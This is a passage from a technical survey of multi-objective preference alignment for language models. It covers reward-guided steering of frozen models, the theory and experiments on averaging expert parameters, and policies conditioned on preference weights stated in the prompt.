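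### Steering a frozen model

MOD's experts are full policies, which take a lot of compute to train if the base model is large. It takes less compute to leave the large model unchanged and train a smaller model to steer it. Steering requires a score for each possible next token, but an ordinary reward model learns to score complete responses. One earlier method, ARGS, scores unfinished text anyway, which is inaccurate. Another, Transfer-Q, extends the text after each candidate token before scoring it, which is slow.

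Xu, Sehwag and colleagues (2024), in *GenARM*, instead train a reward model that is itself a language model. Its reward for a response is the sum of the log-probabilities it assigns to the tokens, so every token has its own score. It trains on the same comparisons as an ordinary reward model. With one such model qᵢ per reward, the next token z after the text so far has probability

p(z) ∝ π₀(z) · q₁(z)^(w₁/β) · … · qₙ(z)^(wₙ/β)

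Xu and colleagues prove that any reward can be written in this form, as a log-probability, after subtracting a constant for each prompt, which leaves the best policy unchanged. The proof concerns whole responses, so GenARM's token-by-token generation involves the same kind of approximation as MOD's.

GenARM took 7.3 seconds to generate 128 tokens, while two earlier methods of steering a frozen model, ARGS and Transfer-Q, took 7.7 and 131 seconds. When GPT-4 judged helpfulness and harmlessness, GenARM's Pareto front was better than that of rewarded soups and comparable to that of multi-objective RLHF. GenARM could also use a 7-billion-parameter reward model to steer a 65-billion-parameter model, which rewarded soups and multi-objective RLHF would have had to fine-tune.

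With n rewards, GenARM runs n reward models alongside the base model. PARM, from Lin, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *PARM*, replaces them with a single reward model that takes the preference weights as an input. Each training step draws random weights and minimizes the weighted sum of the comparison losses, so the model learns to handle trade-offs that GenARM's separate models never see. Xie, Ban and colleagues (2026), in *UniARM*, keep this design but change how the weights act on the reward model. Both papers measured hypervolume on helpfulness and harmlessness with Alpaca-7B as the base model:

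| Method | Lin and colleagues | Xie and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Rewarded soups | 69.8 | 68.5 |
| MOD | 90.0 | 88.7 |
| GenARM | 99.3 | 97.7 |
| PARM | 113.4 | 109.0 |
| UniARM | not tested | 129.2 |

The close agreement supports the ranking of the older methods, but the second column isn't an independent test because Xie and colleagues copied most of the earlier setup. In both papers, the new method came first.

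GenARM did worse by another measure, the weighted reward averaged over all the requested weightings. Lin and colleagues report 0.80 for GenARM, 1.40 for rewarded soups, 2.15 for MOD and 2.59 for PARM. They attribute this to conflicts between separately trained reward models, but the scaling of the exponents may be part of the cause. Lin and colleagues used exponents that sum to 1, while the original GenARM experiment used exponents of up to 5 on the harmlessness model and up to 1 on the helpfulness model. The measure also varies between runs, since Xie and colleagues got 1.78 for GenARM, ahead of rewarded soups.

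Using one reward model saves more time as the number of rewards grows. With three rewards and a 7-billion-parameter base model, Lin and colleagues needed 39 seconds to generate 512 tokens with PARM and 48 with GenARM. A version of MOD that steers a frozen model with small experts took 59 seconds. The reward models in that test had only 1.1 billion parameters each, so running three instead of one added relatively little time. When Xie and colleagues used 7-billion-parameter reward models to steer a 13-billion-parameter model, generating 128 tokens took 18.6 seconds with GenARM and 8.7 with either PARM or UniARM.

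## When mixing parameters reaches Pareto-optimal points

Mixing predictions requires running every expert for each token, while an averaged model runs only once. Averaging loses nothing if the averaged models are Pareto-optimal, which depends mainly on how each reward falls as the parameters move away from that reward's expert. The averages are exactly the Pareto front if every reward falls equally fast in all directions. If a reward falls faster in some directions than in others, another policy can dominate every mixture, though often by only a little. For neural networks in general, averaged models are not guaranteed to be Pareto-optimal.

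With two rewards, the best parameters trace a path from one expert to the other as the preference weight shifts from one reward to the other. The averages lie on the straight line between the experts. How much worse the averages are than the best parameters depends on how far the path bends away from that line.

### Rewards that fall equally in every direction

A smooth function looks quadratic near its maximum, so Rame and colleagues study quadratic rewards. In their simplest case, each reward falls with the squared distance from its own expert:

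Rᵢ(θ) = Rᵢ(θᵢ) − ηᵢ‖θ − θᵢ‖²

Here θᵢ is the expert that maximizes reward i, and the positive number ηᵢ is that reward's curvature, which sets how fast it falls. At the best θ for preference weights w, the gradient of the weighted sum is zero:

w₁η₁(θ − θ₁) + … + w_Nη_N(θ − θ_N) = 0

Solving for θ gives an average of the experts, with mixing coefficients

λᵢ = wᵢηᵢ / (w₁η₁ + … + w_Nη_N)

The best policy for any preference weights is therefore one of the averages. Conversely, an average with coefficients λ is the only optimal policy for preference weights proportional to λᵢ/ηᵢ, so no other policy dominates it.

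Setting λ = w is right for every weighting only if the curvatures match. If the curvatures are 1 and 4 and the preference weights are equal, the right mixing coefficients are 0.2 and 0.8. An even average is also Pareto-optimal, but it suits someone who puts 80 percent of the preference weight on the first reward. Multiplying a reward model's scores by 4 also multiplies its curvature by 4, so a mismatch can arise from the scale of the scores alone.

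With two experts, a developer can correct for this without measuring any curvature. Let Δ₁ = R₁(θ₁) − R₁(θ₂) be the amount by which the first reward drops between its own expert and the other one, and define Δ₂ in the same way for the second reward. Both drops cover the same distance, so their ratio equals the ratio of the curvatures, and the best coefficient on the second expert is

λ₂ = w₂Δ₂ / (w₁Δ₁ + w₂Δ₂)

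The formula uses only the scores of both experts on both rewards. It gives the best average for any pair of quadratic rewards, including pairs for which no average is optimal.

### Rewards that fall faster in some directions

Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Bone Soups*, give an example with just two parameters, x and y:

r₁ = −(x − 1)² − (y − 1)²

r₂ = −(x − 3)² − 4(y + 1)²

The first reward has the same curvature in both directions, but the second falls four times as fast along y as along x. The table compares several settings at equal preference weights.

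| Setting | (x, y) | First reward | Second reward | Weighted sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First expert | (1, 1) | 0 | −20 | −10 |
| Second expert | (3, −1) | −8 | 0 | −4 |
| Even average | (2, 0) | −2 | −5 | −3.5 |
| Best average, λ₂ = 5/7 | (2.43, −0.43) | −4.08 | −1.63 | −2.86 |
| Optimum | (2, −0.6) | −3.56 | −1.64 | −2.6 |

The even average falls 0.9 short of the optimum. Xie and colleagues use this comparison to argue against averaging experts trained on single rewards, but most of the shortfall comes from setting λ = w. The best coefficients reduce it to 0.26.

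No choice of λ removes the rest of the loss. The path of best settings meets the straight line only at the two experts, so each mixture in between is dominated by some other setting. For example, the even average scores (−2, −5), while the setting that is best when the second reward has about 31 percent of the preference weight scores about (−2, −4.03).

Averaging the experts' parameters cannot reach the optimum because it applies one coefficient to both x and y, which need different ones. At equal preference weights, x should lie halfway between the experts, while y should lie 80 percent of the way from the first expert to the second, whose reward is more sensitive to y.

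Rame and colleagues bound this loss for two quadratic rewards whose curvature can differ from one parameter to the next:

loss ≤ w₁²w₂²(MΔ₁ − Δ₂)(MΔ₂ − Δ₁) / [(w₁w₂(M − 1)² + M)(w₁Δ₁ + w₂Δ₂)]

The loss is the gap in weighted reward between the optimum and the best average. M measures how differently the two rewards depend on the parameters. Each parameter has a ratio of the larger of the two rewards' curvatures to the smaller, and M is the largest of these ratios. In the example, the ratio is 1 for x and 4 for y, so M = 4. With Δ₁ = 8 and Δ₂ = 20, the bound on the loss is 0.62, a little over twice the actual loss.

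If the two rewards have identical curvatures, M is 1 and the bound is zero. The bound grows with M, up to a ceiling. When Δ₁ = Δ₂ and the preference weights are equal, the loss is at most 3 percent of Δ₁ for M = 2, 9 percent for M = 4, 17 percent for M = 10, and 25 percent for any M. The ceiling exists because an even average of two experts always keeps three quarters of each gap if the rewards are quadratic.

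Giving each parameter its own coefficient would remove the loss in this setting. Rame and colleagues suggest estimating the curvatures with Fisher matrices, which measure how sensitive a model's predictions are to each parameter, but these matrices are hard to compute for networks with billions of parameters. Curvature can also depend on combinations of parameters, which separate coefficients would not fully correct for.

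### Whether closeness helps

In *Steerable Adversarial Scenario Generation through Test-Time Preference Alignment*, Nie, Mei and colleagues (2025) extend the theory beyond quadratic rewards. They average the parameters of two models that generate traffic scenarios for testing self-driving cars, one tuned more toward causing crashes and the other more toward realistic driving. Their theorem assumes that both rewards are smooth and curve downward at some minimum rate in every direction. The best average then falls short of the optimum by at most a constant times the squared distance between the two models' parameters.

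This bound can be small even when averaging loses a large share of the gap between the experts. Halving the distance between the experts quarters the bound, but with quadratic rewards it also quarters Δ₁ and Δ₂, so averaging loses the same share of a smaller gap. A developer could make the bound as small as desired by barely training the experts, but that would leave almost nothing to trade off.

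The KL penalty gives a better reason to expect close experts to mix well. As Shi and colleagues note, a policy's reward minus its penalty equals a constant minus β · KL(π ‖ πᵢ), where πᵢ is the exact optimum for reward i. When π and πᵢ are both close to the reference model, this divergence is roughly quadratic in the difference between their parameters, and its curvature depends on the reference model, not on the reward. All the penalized totals therefore have nearly the same curvature in each direction, so M is close to 1 and λ = w is close to optimal.

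By this argument, a larger β should make averaging safer, although it also shortens the front. The argument assumes that the network can represent each πᵢ and that training finds it. It also applies to penalized totals, while most published fronts plot only the rewards, whose curvatures can be very different from those of the totals.

### Networks for which no average is optimal

Shi and colleagues prove that the Pareto optimality hypothesis behind rewarded soups fails in general. When training uses a KL penalty, for some combinations of network, rewards and preference weights, no average of the optimal experts is optimal. The theorem also covers most of the other divergences they consider. *Multi-Objective Reward and Preference Optimization* (2025) restates the theorem, using a small network with three possible responses.

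As an example, suppose each of three rewards gives 1 to a different response and 0 to the others, β is 1, and the reference model finds all three responses equally likely. The network computes its logits by multiplying a 3 × 3 matrix by a list of three numbers. The first expert has a 1 in the first position of the list and in the top left corner of the matrix, with zeros elsewhere, and the other two experts follow the same pattern for their own positions. Averaging the experts' parameters with weights λ₁, λ₂ and λ₃ puts those weights in the list and on the diagonal of the matrix, so the logits are λ₁², λ₂² and λ₃².

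With preference weights of 0, 1/3 and 2/3, the best policy has logits that rise in two steps of 1/3. This requires λ₂ to be at least 0.58 and λ₃ at least 0.82, but mixing coefficients must sum to 1, so no parameter average is optimal.

The theorem shows that such cases exist, but not that they are common or that averaging falls far short of the optimum in them. In this case, the best average still achieves about 88 percent of the possible improvement over the reference model, measured by reward minus penalty. Setting λ = w achieves 87 percent.

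Shi and colleagues also describe a more severe failure involving two matrices in an attention layer, the part of a network that relates tokens to one another. Flipping the sign of every number in both matrices doesn't change their product, so the network's output stays the same. But averaging the flipped network equally with the original sets both matrices to zero. Experts that start from the same model are unlikely to fail this way, because fine-tuning would have to move one expert's matrices all the way to the flipped values.

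### Networks whose logits are linear in the parameters

Averaging parameters is better justified when the experts differ only in a final linear layer. Each logit is then a weighted sum of features that all the experts share, so averaging the layer's parameters also averages the logits. This is the same as mixing predictions with λ = w. The averaged model makes the same approximation as MOD, which applies the product rule one token at a time, but it needs only one forward pass per token.

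Rame and colleagues show that something similar holds approximately for whole networks. If two experts are close, averaging their parameters gives nearly the same predictions as averaging their outputs, with an error that grows with the squared distance between the experts. In their captioning experiment, averaging the predictions worked better but doubled the computation needed to run the model. In Nie and colleagues' traffic models, averaging parameters produced a better front than averaging logits, so closeness to the averaged predictions isn't always the right measure of success.

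The approximation fails far from the experts. Shi and colleagues tested this with two safety models by setting the coefficients to 5 and −4, which rewards helpfulness and penalizes harmlessness. Mixing the models' predictions still produced readable and very harmful answers, but the model with mixed parameters only repeated the word "Start".

Tangent-space fine-tuning makes the approximation exact by replacing the network with its linear approximation around the initial model:

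f(x; θ) = f(x; θ₀) + J(x)(θ − θ₀)

Here f gives the logits, and J(x) contains their derivatives with respect to the parameters at θ₀. Mixing the parameters of two such models with coefficients that sum to 1 mixes their logits exactly, with the same coefficients. *Tangent Space Fine-Tuning for Directional Preference Alignment in Large Language Models* tests this with DPO on Llama-3.2-1B, using 6,000 comparisons for helpfulness and 6,000 for verbosity. On 100 prompts, the linearized models were more helpful than ordinary DPO mixtures at similar verbosity across nearly the whole front.

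The difference was largest outside the range between the experts. When the coefficient on the verbosity update rose as high as 5 while the one on helpfulness stayed at 1, some ordinary mixtures became much less helpful or changed abruptly, while the linearized ones kept changing smoothly. Linearized training took about 3.5 hours per objective instead of 2.5, because each pass through the network also computes the effect of the derivatives.

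This test is small, and it is easy in one respect, because the helpfulness and verbosity updates were nearly perpendicular in most layers even with ordinary DPO. It therefore provides little evidence about rewards that change the parameters in opposite directions. It also lacks a comparison with mixing the predictions of ordinary experts, which would show whether restricting the network to its linear approximation loses anything.

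### How well the theory fits experiments

The theory for quadratic rewards predicts that a mixture with coefficient λ on the second expert keeps a share 1 − λ² of the gap between the experts on the first reward, and 1 − (1 − λ)² of the gap on the second. In their work on VC-Soup, Xu and colleagues report one mixture suitable for testing this. Their helpfulness expert scored 2.37 for helpfulness and −2.56 for harmlessness, their harmlessness expert scored −1.62 and 1.12, and an average of the two scored 1.62 and −0.01. The average therefore kept 81 percent of the gap in helpfulness and 69 percent of the gap in harmlessness. Given the first figure, the formulas predict 68 percent for the second.

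A single mixture could fit the theory by chance, and other results fit it less well. When Rame and colleagues varied λ between two captioning experts, ROUGE changed quadratically, as predicted, but BLEU changed linearly. A reward levels off near its maximum, so the linear change implies that the BLEU expert had not reached one. The theory assumes that every expert has, but experts trained for a limited time under a KL penalty will often violate this assumption.

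In practice, the most important condition is a shared starting model. Rame and colleagues found linear mode connectivity in several kinds of network, with both low-rank adapters and full fine-tuning, even with longer training. But linear mode connectivity is a weak requirement. Every average in the two-parameter example meets it, and none is Pareto-optimal.

Reward conflict seems to matter more for Pareto optimality. Rame and colleagues compared several pairs of captioning rewards and found that soups gained most over multi-objective RLHF when the rewards were similar. With ROUGE and a version of BLEU that counts four-word phrases, the soups' front was well above that of multi-objective RLHF. Training on METEOR, another measure of overlap with human captions, made the other scores worse. When they paired METEOR with single-word BLEU, multi-objective RLHF did better than the soups.

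Image generation followed the same pattern. The soups beat multi-objective RLHF when two scorers both measured aesthetic quality, but their results got worse with an added scorer for explicit content, whose scores tended to fall as image quality rose. Rame and colleagues suggest that experts trained on opposed rewards may end up further apart, which could break linear mode connectivity, or that the rewards' curvatures may differ more, which raises M. Their experiments don't distinguish between these explanations.

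A mixture may also perform poorly because the problem is hard, rather than because averaging failed. In one experiment, a model had to locate objects in images, with separate rewards for small, medium and large objects. An equal average of the three experts did only about as well as the initial model, but so did a model trained on all three rewards together.

Averaging also cancels some of the random errors in separately trained models, which is why model soups improve accuracy even on a single task, where there is no trade-off to make. Rame and colleagues suspect that this explains the cases in which their soups beat multi-objective RLHF. If so, a soup that matches multi-objective RLHF may be losing some performance to the bend in the path and regaining it because averaging cancels errors.

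### Training experts on blends of rewards

Training the experts closer to the trade-offs that people will request reduces the loss, because a short stretch of a smooth path is nearly straight. Halving the stretch between two experts cuts the distance between the path and the line to about a quarter, and the lost reward to about a sixteenth.

Rame and colleagues had already improved their captioning front by adding a model trained on an equal blend of the rewards. Bone Soups trains every expert on a blend, without increasing the number of experts. In each expert's blend, a share d of the weight goes to that expert's main reward and the rest is split equally among the other rewards.

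In the two-parameter example with d = 0.6, the experts are at (2.2, −0.71) and (1.8, −0.45). Their even average, (2, −0.58), loses less than 0.001 compared with the optimum, while the even average of the original experts lost 0.9.

The mixing coefficients have to change as well. Write each expert's blend as a column of a matrix B. Mixing the experts with coefficients λ then corresponds to the overall blend Bλ, and setting this equal to the requested preference weights gives

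λ = B⁻¹w

With three rewards and d = 0.6, each expert has a weight of 0.6 on its own reward and 0.2 on each of the others. Target weights of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3 then give mixing coefficients of 0, 0.75 and 0.25. The first expert has a coefficient of 0 because the other two already give the first reward its target weight of 0.2.

This rule treats the best parameters as a linear function of the preference weights, so it is exact at the experts and approximate elsewhere. When Xie and colleagues used λ = w with the same experts, the results were worse on all three pairs of question-answering rewards, and worse than rewarded soups on one pair. This is probably because λ = w keeps every policy inside the range of blends the experts trained on, which cuts off the ends of the front.

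The drawback of blended experts is that the extremes require extrapolation. In the two-parameter example, someone who cares only about the first reward needs coefficients of 3 and −2. The resulting model scores −0.87 on that reward, while an expert trained on that reward alone scores 0. These coefficients grow as d approaches an equal split, and larger coefficients amplify training errors more. Nie and colleagues, who also train their experts on opposing blends, prove for a simple quadratic case that averaging is exactly optimal only for preference weights between the two blends.

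Xie and colleagues tested Bone Soups on question answering with T5-large, and on assistant and summarization tasks with LLaMA-2 7B. They tried d = 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8 in training runs a fifth of the full length and kept the best value. The table gives hypervolumes (higher is better).

| Pair of rewards | Rewarded soups | MOD | Multi-objective RLHF | Bone Soups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness, harmlessness | 1.06 | 1.08 | not reported | 1.24 |
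| Helpfulness, humor | 1.12 | 1.09 | not reported | 1.24 |
| Summary faithfulness, overall preference | 0.61 | 0.62 | not reported | 1.12 |
| Factuality, relevance | 0.28 | not reported | 0.27 | 0.35 |
| Completeness, relevance | 0.82 | not reported | 0.61 | 0.86 |
| Factuality, completeness | 0.17 | not reported | 0.16 | 0.20 |

Bone Soups beat rewarded soups on every pair. On the question-answering pairs, it did so at all three values of d, though sometimes narrowly. On summaries, Rewards-in-Context reached a higher hypervolume, 1.23, but only six of its policies were undominated, compared with eleven for Bone Soups. In a question-answering test with all three rewards, multi-objective RLHF dominated rewarded soups, and Bone Soups dominated both.

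The figures for multi-objective RLHF understate what it can do, because its fronts contained only two or three policies, while those of the soups had nine to eleven. After mixing, Bone Soups moves the model 10 to 50 percent further from the initial model, by an amount chosen on validation data. Xie and colleagues ran the baselines with their original settings, which don't include this step, so part of the improvement over rewarded soups may come from moving further. Applying the same step to rewarded soups would show how much. GPT-4 also preferred Bone Soups to rewarded soups on factuality and relevance, but no humans judged the responses.

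### Training experts on compatible comparisons

VC-Soup instead removes conflicting comparisons from the experts' training data. Xu and colleagues measure how well the rewards agree on a pair of responses by the cosine similarity between the pair's rescaled reward gaps and a vector of ones. The similarity is 1 when the preferred response leads by the same amount on every reward, and negative when the gaps sum to less than zero. With two rewards, a threshold of about 0.71 keeps only pairs where both gaps are positive.

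After filtering, the experts' parameters were closer together, and their updates pointed in more similar directions in every layer. In another experiment, Xu and colleagues trained one expert on all of its data and mixed it with experts trained on increasingly strictly filtered data. Stricter filtering improved the mixtures, which lost less of one reward as they gained more of the other.

They take these results as evidence that compatible updates make merging work better. The scores from their ablation, averaged over 200 test prompts, allow a closer look:

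| Model | Helpfulness | Harmlessness |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness expert, all data | 2.37 | −2.56 |
| Harmlessness expert, all data | −1.62 | 1.12 |
| Average of the two | 1.62 | −0.01 |
| Helpfulness expert, filtered data | 2.10 | 0.12 |
| Harmlessness expert, filtered data | 1.25 | 0.71 |
| Average of the two (VC-Soup) | 2.20 | 0.57 |

VC-Soup's average of filtered experts and its filtered helpfulness expert alone both dominate the average of the unfiltered experts, so much of the improvement comes from better experts. Merging also helps, since the filtered average is more helpful than either of its experts and nearly as harmless as the more harmless one.

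Filtering shortens the front. It reduces the gap between the experts from 3.99 points to 0.85 on helpfulness and from 3.67 to 0.59 on harmlessness.

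## One model that reads the preference weights in its prompt

To build a conditioned policy, the developer trains one model on many trade-offs instead of combining experts. Each request begins with a line that states the trade-off, such as "Be 80% harmless, 20% helpful". The network keeps its ordinary architecture and takes about as much compute to run as any single model. But the model has to learn how the numbers should affect its answers. When Lee and colleagues put such lines in front of requests to a model without this training, its responses barely changed.

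### Asking for scores

Yang, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Rewards-in-Context*, write scores into the prompt instead of weights. Their method starts from an existing data set of prompts and responses and needs no reinforcement learning:

1. Score every response with every reward model, rescale each reward to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and add the scores to the prompt.
2. Fine-tune the model to reproduce each response from its labeled prompt. Poor responses stay in the data, so the model also learns what low scores look like.
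3. Have the model answer 20,000 of the prompts with high scores requested: the maximum on every reward but one, and a random value on the last. Score the new responses, discard those that fall below the 70th percentile on every reward, and train on the rest along with some of the original data.

The third step adds responses near the front, which are rare in the original data. SteerLM, an earlier method from 2023, also trained on prompts labeled with several scores but did not aim for the best trade-offs. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026) object in *Meta-Aligner* that when a response misses its target, supervised methods with fixed targets discard the trade-off it does show. Step 1 avoids this by using the scores each response received.

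A user who wants 80 percent harmlessness has weights, while the model expects scores. A weight has no units, so converting it takes the lowest and highest scores worth requesting for each reward:

targetᵢ = minᵢ + zᵢ · (maxᵢ − minᵢ)

Here zᵢ lies between 0 and 1 and depends on the weights. Yang and colleagues compare three rules for setting it. The table shows each rule's targets for two rewards that range from −4 to 4, roughly the range Yang and colleagues use.

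| Weights | Linear rule | Circle rule | Square rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.5 | 0, 0 | 1.7, 1.7 | 4, 4 |
| 0.8, 0.2 | 2.4, −2.4 | 3.8, −2.1 | 4, −0.8 |
| 1, 0 | 4, −4 | 4, −4 | 4, −4 |

The linear rule sets zᵢ = wᵢ and gave the worst results, possibly because, as the first row shows, equal weights give a target of 0 for both rewards, which is only the average of the data set. The circle rule assumes that the front is a quarter circle and divides each weight by the length of the vector w. The square rule assumes a square front, where all the rewards can reach their maximum at once. Applied strictly, it would set every target to the maximum regardless of the weights, so Yang and colleagues lower the target for any reward whose weight is below 1/n. The circle and square rules produced similar fronts, and Yang and colleagues chose the square rule for its simplicity. Gu and colleagues later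 blamed that rule for the uneven front they got from this method.

If the maximum of the score range is too low, nobody requests the model's best responses, and if it is too high, the prompt contains scores unlike any in the training data. A few outliers can distort the data set's minimum and maximum, so Yang and colleagues used those of 50,000 random draws from a normal distribution instead.

With Llama-2 7B, Rewards-in-Context produced better fronts than rewarded soups and multi-objective RLHF, both on assistant tasks and on Reddit summaries. The lead on summaries was large, but part of it probably came from the starting models. The reinforcement learning methods started from a fine-tuned model whose summaries had already become less faithful to the posts, while Rewards-in-Context started from the base model. On the assistant task, Rewards-in-Context took 153 GPU hours, against 623 for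 the soups and 1,477 for five runs of multi-objective RLHF. Lee and colleagues later found that Rewards-in-Context took 20.1 GPU hours, slightly more than training two experts for a soup.

The method failed when two rewards tended to rise together. Yang and colleagues tried pairs with correlations of 0.60 and 0.35 and got no clear front from either. They suspect that the model followed only one of the two targets. This is plausible because, when rewards are correlated, few training responses score high on one and low on the other.

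### Ranking responses by the requested weights

Supervised training teaches a model to imitate responses, and only the filtering in step 3 favors better ones. *Robust Multi-Objective Preference Alignment with Online DPO* (Gupta, Sullivan and colleagues, 2025) instead trains the model on comparisons between its own responses. For each prompt, the method, MO-ODPO, draws preference weights at random, rounds them to one decimal place and writes them in front of the prompt. The policy generates two responses, and the reward models score both without the weights in their input. The response with the higher weighted sum becomes the preferred one in an ordinary DPO update. The rewards need a common scale, roughly 0 to 1, because otherwise the reward that varies most would determine most of the comparisons.

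As Lee and colleagues point out, the loss depends only on which response has the higher weighted sum of rewards, not on the size of the gap. Suppose one response is 1 point more helpful and 2 points less harmless than the other. It is preferred whenever helpfulness has more than 2/3 of the weight, so the pair has the same label at 0.7 as at 1. Gradual changes in behavior have to come from many pairs whose labels flip at different weights. If both rewards favor the same response, the weights have no effect on the label.

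Gupta and colleagues trained two sizes of Google's PaLM 2 on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data and on Reddit summaries, and tested each policy at eleven weightings. With similar amounts of training compute, MO-ODPO's fronts dominated those of rewarded soups, Rewards-in-Context and a conditioned policy trained by reinforcement learning, but did not fully dominate the front of a soup of experts trained with online DPO. Those experts scored higher on their own rewards, but mixing them gave worse compromises between the rewards.

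A larger model, Gemini 1.0 Ultra, then compared 1,000 responses from each method at preference weights of 0.8/0.2 and 0.2/0.8. MO-ODPO's win rate was 3 to 15 percent higher than its competitors'. It was lowest against the conditioned policy trained by reinforcement learning, which suggests that much of the advantage over soups comes from training with the preference weights in the prompt rather than from DPO.

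In one published example, a user asks how to use a fake identity to get a job as a bank teller. With 80 percent of the weight on helpfulness, the MO-ODPO policy advised against it and listed the risks, while the reinforcement learning policy recommended a fake résumé. Most people would consider the first answer better, but it doesn't obviously follow the weights more closely. Gupta and colleagues caution that weights can guide the results but not guarantee them.

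The method also seems to need a lot of training or a responsive starting model. MO-ODPO's front was short after one pass through the summary data and widened with further passes, while the front from Rewards-in-Context was wide early on but then stopped improving. When Lee and colleagues reimplemented MO-ODPO with low-rank adapters on LLaMA-2 7B, its front stayed collapsed even after several passes. They attribute this to their setting, since Gupta and colleagues fine-tuned all the parameters of a larger model. If a model's responses to a prompt hardly differ in helpfulness or harmlessness to begin with, the model learns little from ranking them by different weights.

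### Which weights to train on

Methods that draw training weights at random usually use the Dirichlet distribution, which produces non-negative numbers that sum to 1. With two rewards, it has two parameters, α₁ and α₂. When both are 1, all weightings are equally likely. Larger values make balanced weightings more likely, while smaller values favor the extremes. At (0.5, 0.5), one of the rewards gets less than a tenth of the weight in about 41 percent of draws, compared with about 0.2 percent at (5, 5).

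No single distribution for sampling the preference weights works for every pair of rewards. Using reinforcement learning on Anthropic's data, Lee and colleagues compared the settings (0.5, 0.5), (1, 1) and (5, 5). The center-heavy setting, (5, 5), gave the best front for harmlessness and helpfulness. For humor and helpfulness, (5, 5) collapsed the front, and the edge-heavy setting, (0.5, 0.5), recovered it. Gupta and colleagues found a similar reversal with DPO. On helpfulness and harmlessness, sampling too often near the extremes produced a policy that could give helpful answers or harmless ones but nothing in between. On summaries, sampling too often near the center produced a policy that behaved almost the same at every weighting.

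The strength of the conflict between rewards may explain the pattern. On Anthropic's data, the harmlessness and helpfulness scorers ranked a pair of responses the same way only 26 percent of the time, compared with 38 percent for humor and helpfulness. When rewards conflict strongly, moderate changes in the weights often change which response is better, so training on central weights is enough for the policy to learn to vary its answers, but it may need training on extreme weights when the conflict is weaker.

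Lee and colleagues also show how training for the best average can sacrifice performance on some weightings. Suppose that hard weightings make up 10 percent of the draws. A policy that gains 1 point on the other 90 percent and loses 1 point on the hard ones raises its average by 0.8, so training favors it. This example depends on the model being unable to do well on both groups at once. A model with enough capacity and training could gain on the easy weightings without losing on the hard ones.

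### Training on the weights that score worst

MAESTRO, the method Lee and colleagues propose, adjusts the distribution during training. It treats training as a contest between the policy, with parameters θ, and an adversary that controls the Dirichlet settings:

maximize over θ, minimize over α: E[w₁J₁(θ, w) + … + wₙJₙ(θ, w)], with w drawn from Dirichlet(α)

Jᵢ(θ, w) is the average score on reward i when the prompt states the weights w. An unrestricted adversary would put all its probability on the worst weighting, and training would jump from one weighting to another. The Dirichlet distribution, with its parameters capped at 100, keeps the sampled weightings spread over a neighborhood instead.

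The settings start at 1. Each iteration then has five steps:

1. Draw eight prompts, with weights from the current distribution, and generate and score a response to each.
2. Turn each score r into an approximate rank between 0 and 1, by averaging σ(r − r′) over the scores r′ of the other seven responses. The payoff R of a response is the weighted sum of its ranks.
3. For each reward, compute gᵢ, the batch average of (R − R̄) · (log wᵢ − E[log wᵢ]), where R̄ is the mean payoff. It is positive when responses with more weight on reward i have higher payoffs.
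4. Multiply αᵢ by exp(−η · gᵢ), where η is a step size, set to 0.1 for two rewards.
5. Draw 64 prompts with weights from the new distribution, and update the policy with PPO on the ordinary weighted sum of rewards, including the KL penalty.

Suppose g is 0.5 for harmlessness and −0.5 for helpfulness. The settings change from (1, 1) to about (0.95, 1.05), and the average weight on harmlessness falls from 0.5 to 0.475. If balanced weights do worst, both values of g are negative, both settings rise, and the draws move toward the center. Multiplying instead of adding keeps the settings positive. The ranks prevent a reward with large values from dominating the adversary's update, and unlike Rewards-in-Context, they don't require the developer to know any reward's range. When Lee and colleagues rescaled the rewards by known ranges instead, the fronts hardly changed.

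A weighting can have a low weighted reward even when it needs no more training. In the first section's table, the best achievable weighted reward is 8 at either extreme but only 5.5 at equal weights. A policy that was optimal at every weighting would therefore score lowest near equal weights, and the adversary would keep choosing those weightings for training. Measuring the shortfall from the best achievable reward would fix this, but finding that reward requires training a separate policy for each weighting.

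The paper's optimality result depends on the strong assumption that one setting of the model's parameters comes within ε of the best weighted reward at every weighting. Such a policy's worst case is then within ε of the best possible. If ε is 0, then wherever all the weights are positive, the policy is also Pareto-optimal among those the model can represent. The result doesn't show that training finds such a policy, and a policy with the best worst case need not be Pareto-optimal at each weighting. The result also gives no reason to prefer an adversary to a fixed distribution of weightings, because with ε = 0 the same policy would be optimal under any such distribution. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that the rank-based update is a heuristic, and it doesn't exactly follow the gradient of the objective above.

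The case for the adversary therefore depends on the ablation. On harmlessness and helpfulness, MAESTRO's front was as wide as the one from center-heavy sampling and somewhat better at every point along it. A developer could try several fixed distributions and keep the best, but that takes extra runs and would not have matched MAESTRO on humor and helpfulness, where it clearly beat all three fixed distributions.

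The prompt also contains a short description of each objective, and removing these descriptions made the front narrower at the extremes. Because the objectives appear as text, Lee and colleagues could test a policy on a pair of objectives it had not trained on by changing only the prefix. They used instructions about humor and helpfulness to test the policy trained on harmlessness and helpfulness, and did the reverse with the other policy. Each policy covered most of a front, with a range four to five times that of the untrained model given the same instructions.

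They conclude that the policy has learned to act on stated preferences in general. The test is fairly easy, though, because both reward pairs include helpfulness. The humor scorer also rates short, casual replies higher than long explanations, so a policy that had learned only when to write less could move along the new front. A pair of entirely new rewards would be a harder test.

### Making the rewards follow the weights

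He, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *One Model for All*, give the weights a second job. Their method, MOC, trains a conditioned policy with PPO on a weighted sum of rewards, but it also treats the weights as targets for the rewards themselves. It rescales each reward by its running mean and standard deviation:

scaled reward = 1 + (r − mean) / (2 · standard deviation)

It then measures the mean squared difference between the scaled rewards and the weights, and penalizes whatever exceeds 0.1.

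In a toy problem, an agent has 200 steps in which to fish or gather wood, and each attempt succeeds half the time. However it divides its time, it collects about 100 items, so the Pareto front is a straight line. Policies trained on a weighted sum mostly ended up collecting one kind of item, which is optimal because, with unequal weights, the sum is highest when the agent collects only the item with the larger weight. A single MOC policy, given different weights, collected the two items in roughly the requested proportions. In MOC, "80 percent fish" therefore means that fish should make up 80 percent of the items collected, whereas in a weighted sum it sets the value of a fish relative to a piece of wood.

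For language models, the scaling makes the targets rather odd. A scaled reward of 1 is the running average, so a weight of 0.8 corresponds to a target 0.4 standard deviations below average, and a weight of 0.2 to a target 1.6 standard deviations below. When a reward is above its target, the penalty pushes it down, even if the other reward doesn't improve. This should help spread the policies out, but it can also keep them below the Pareto front.

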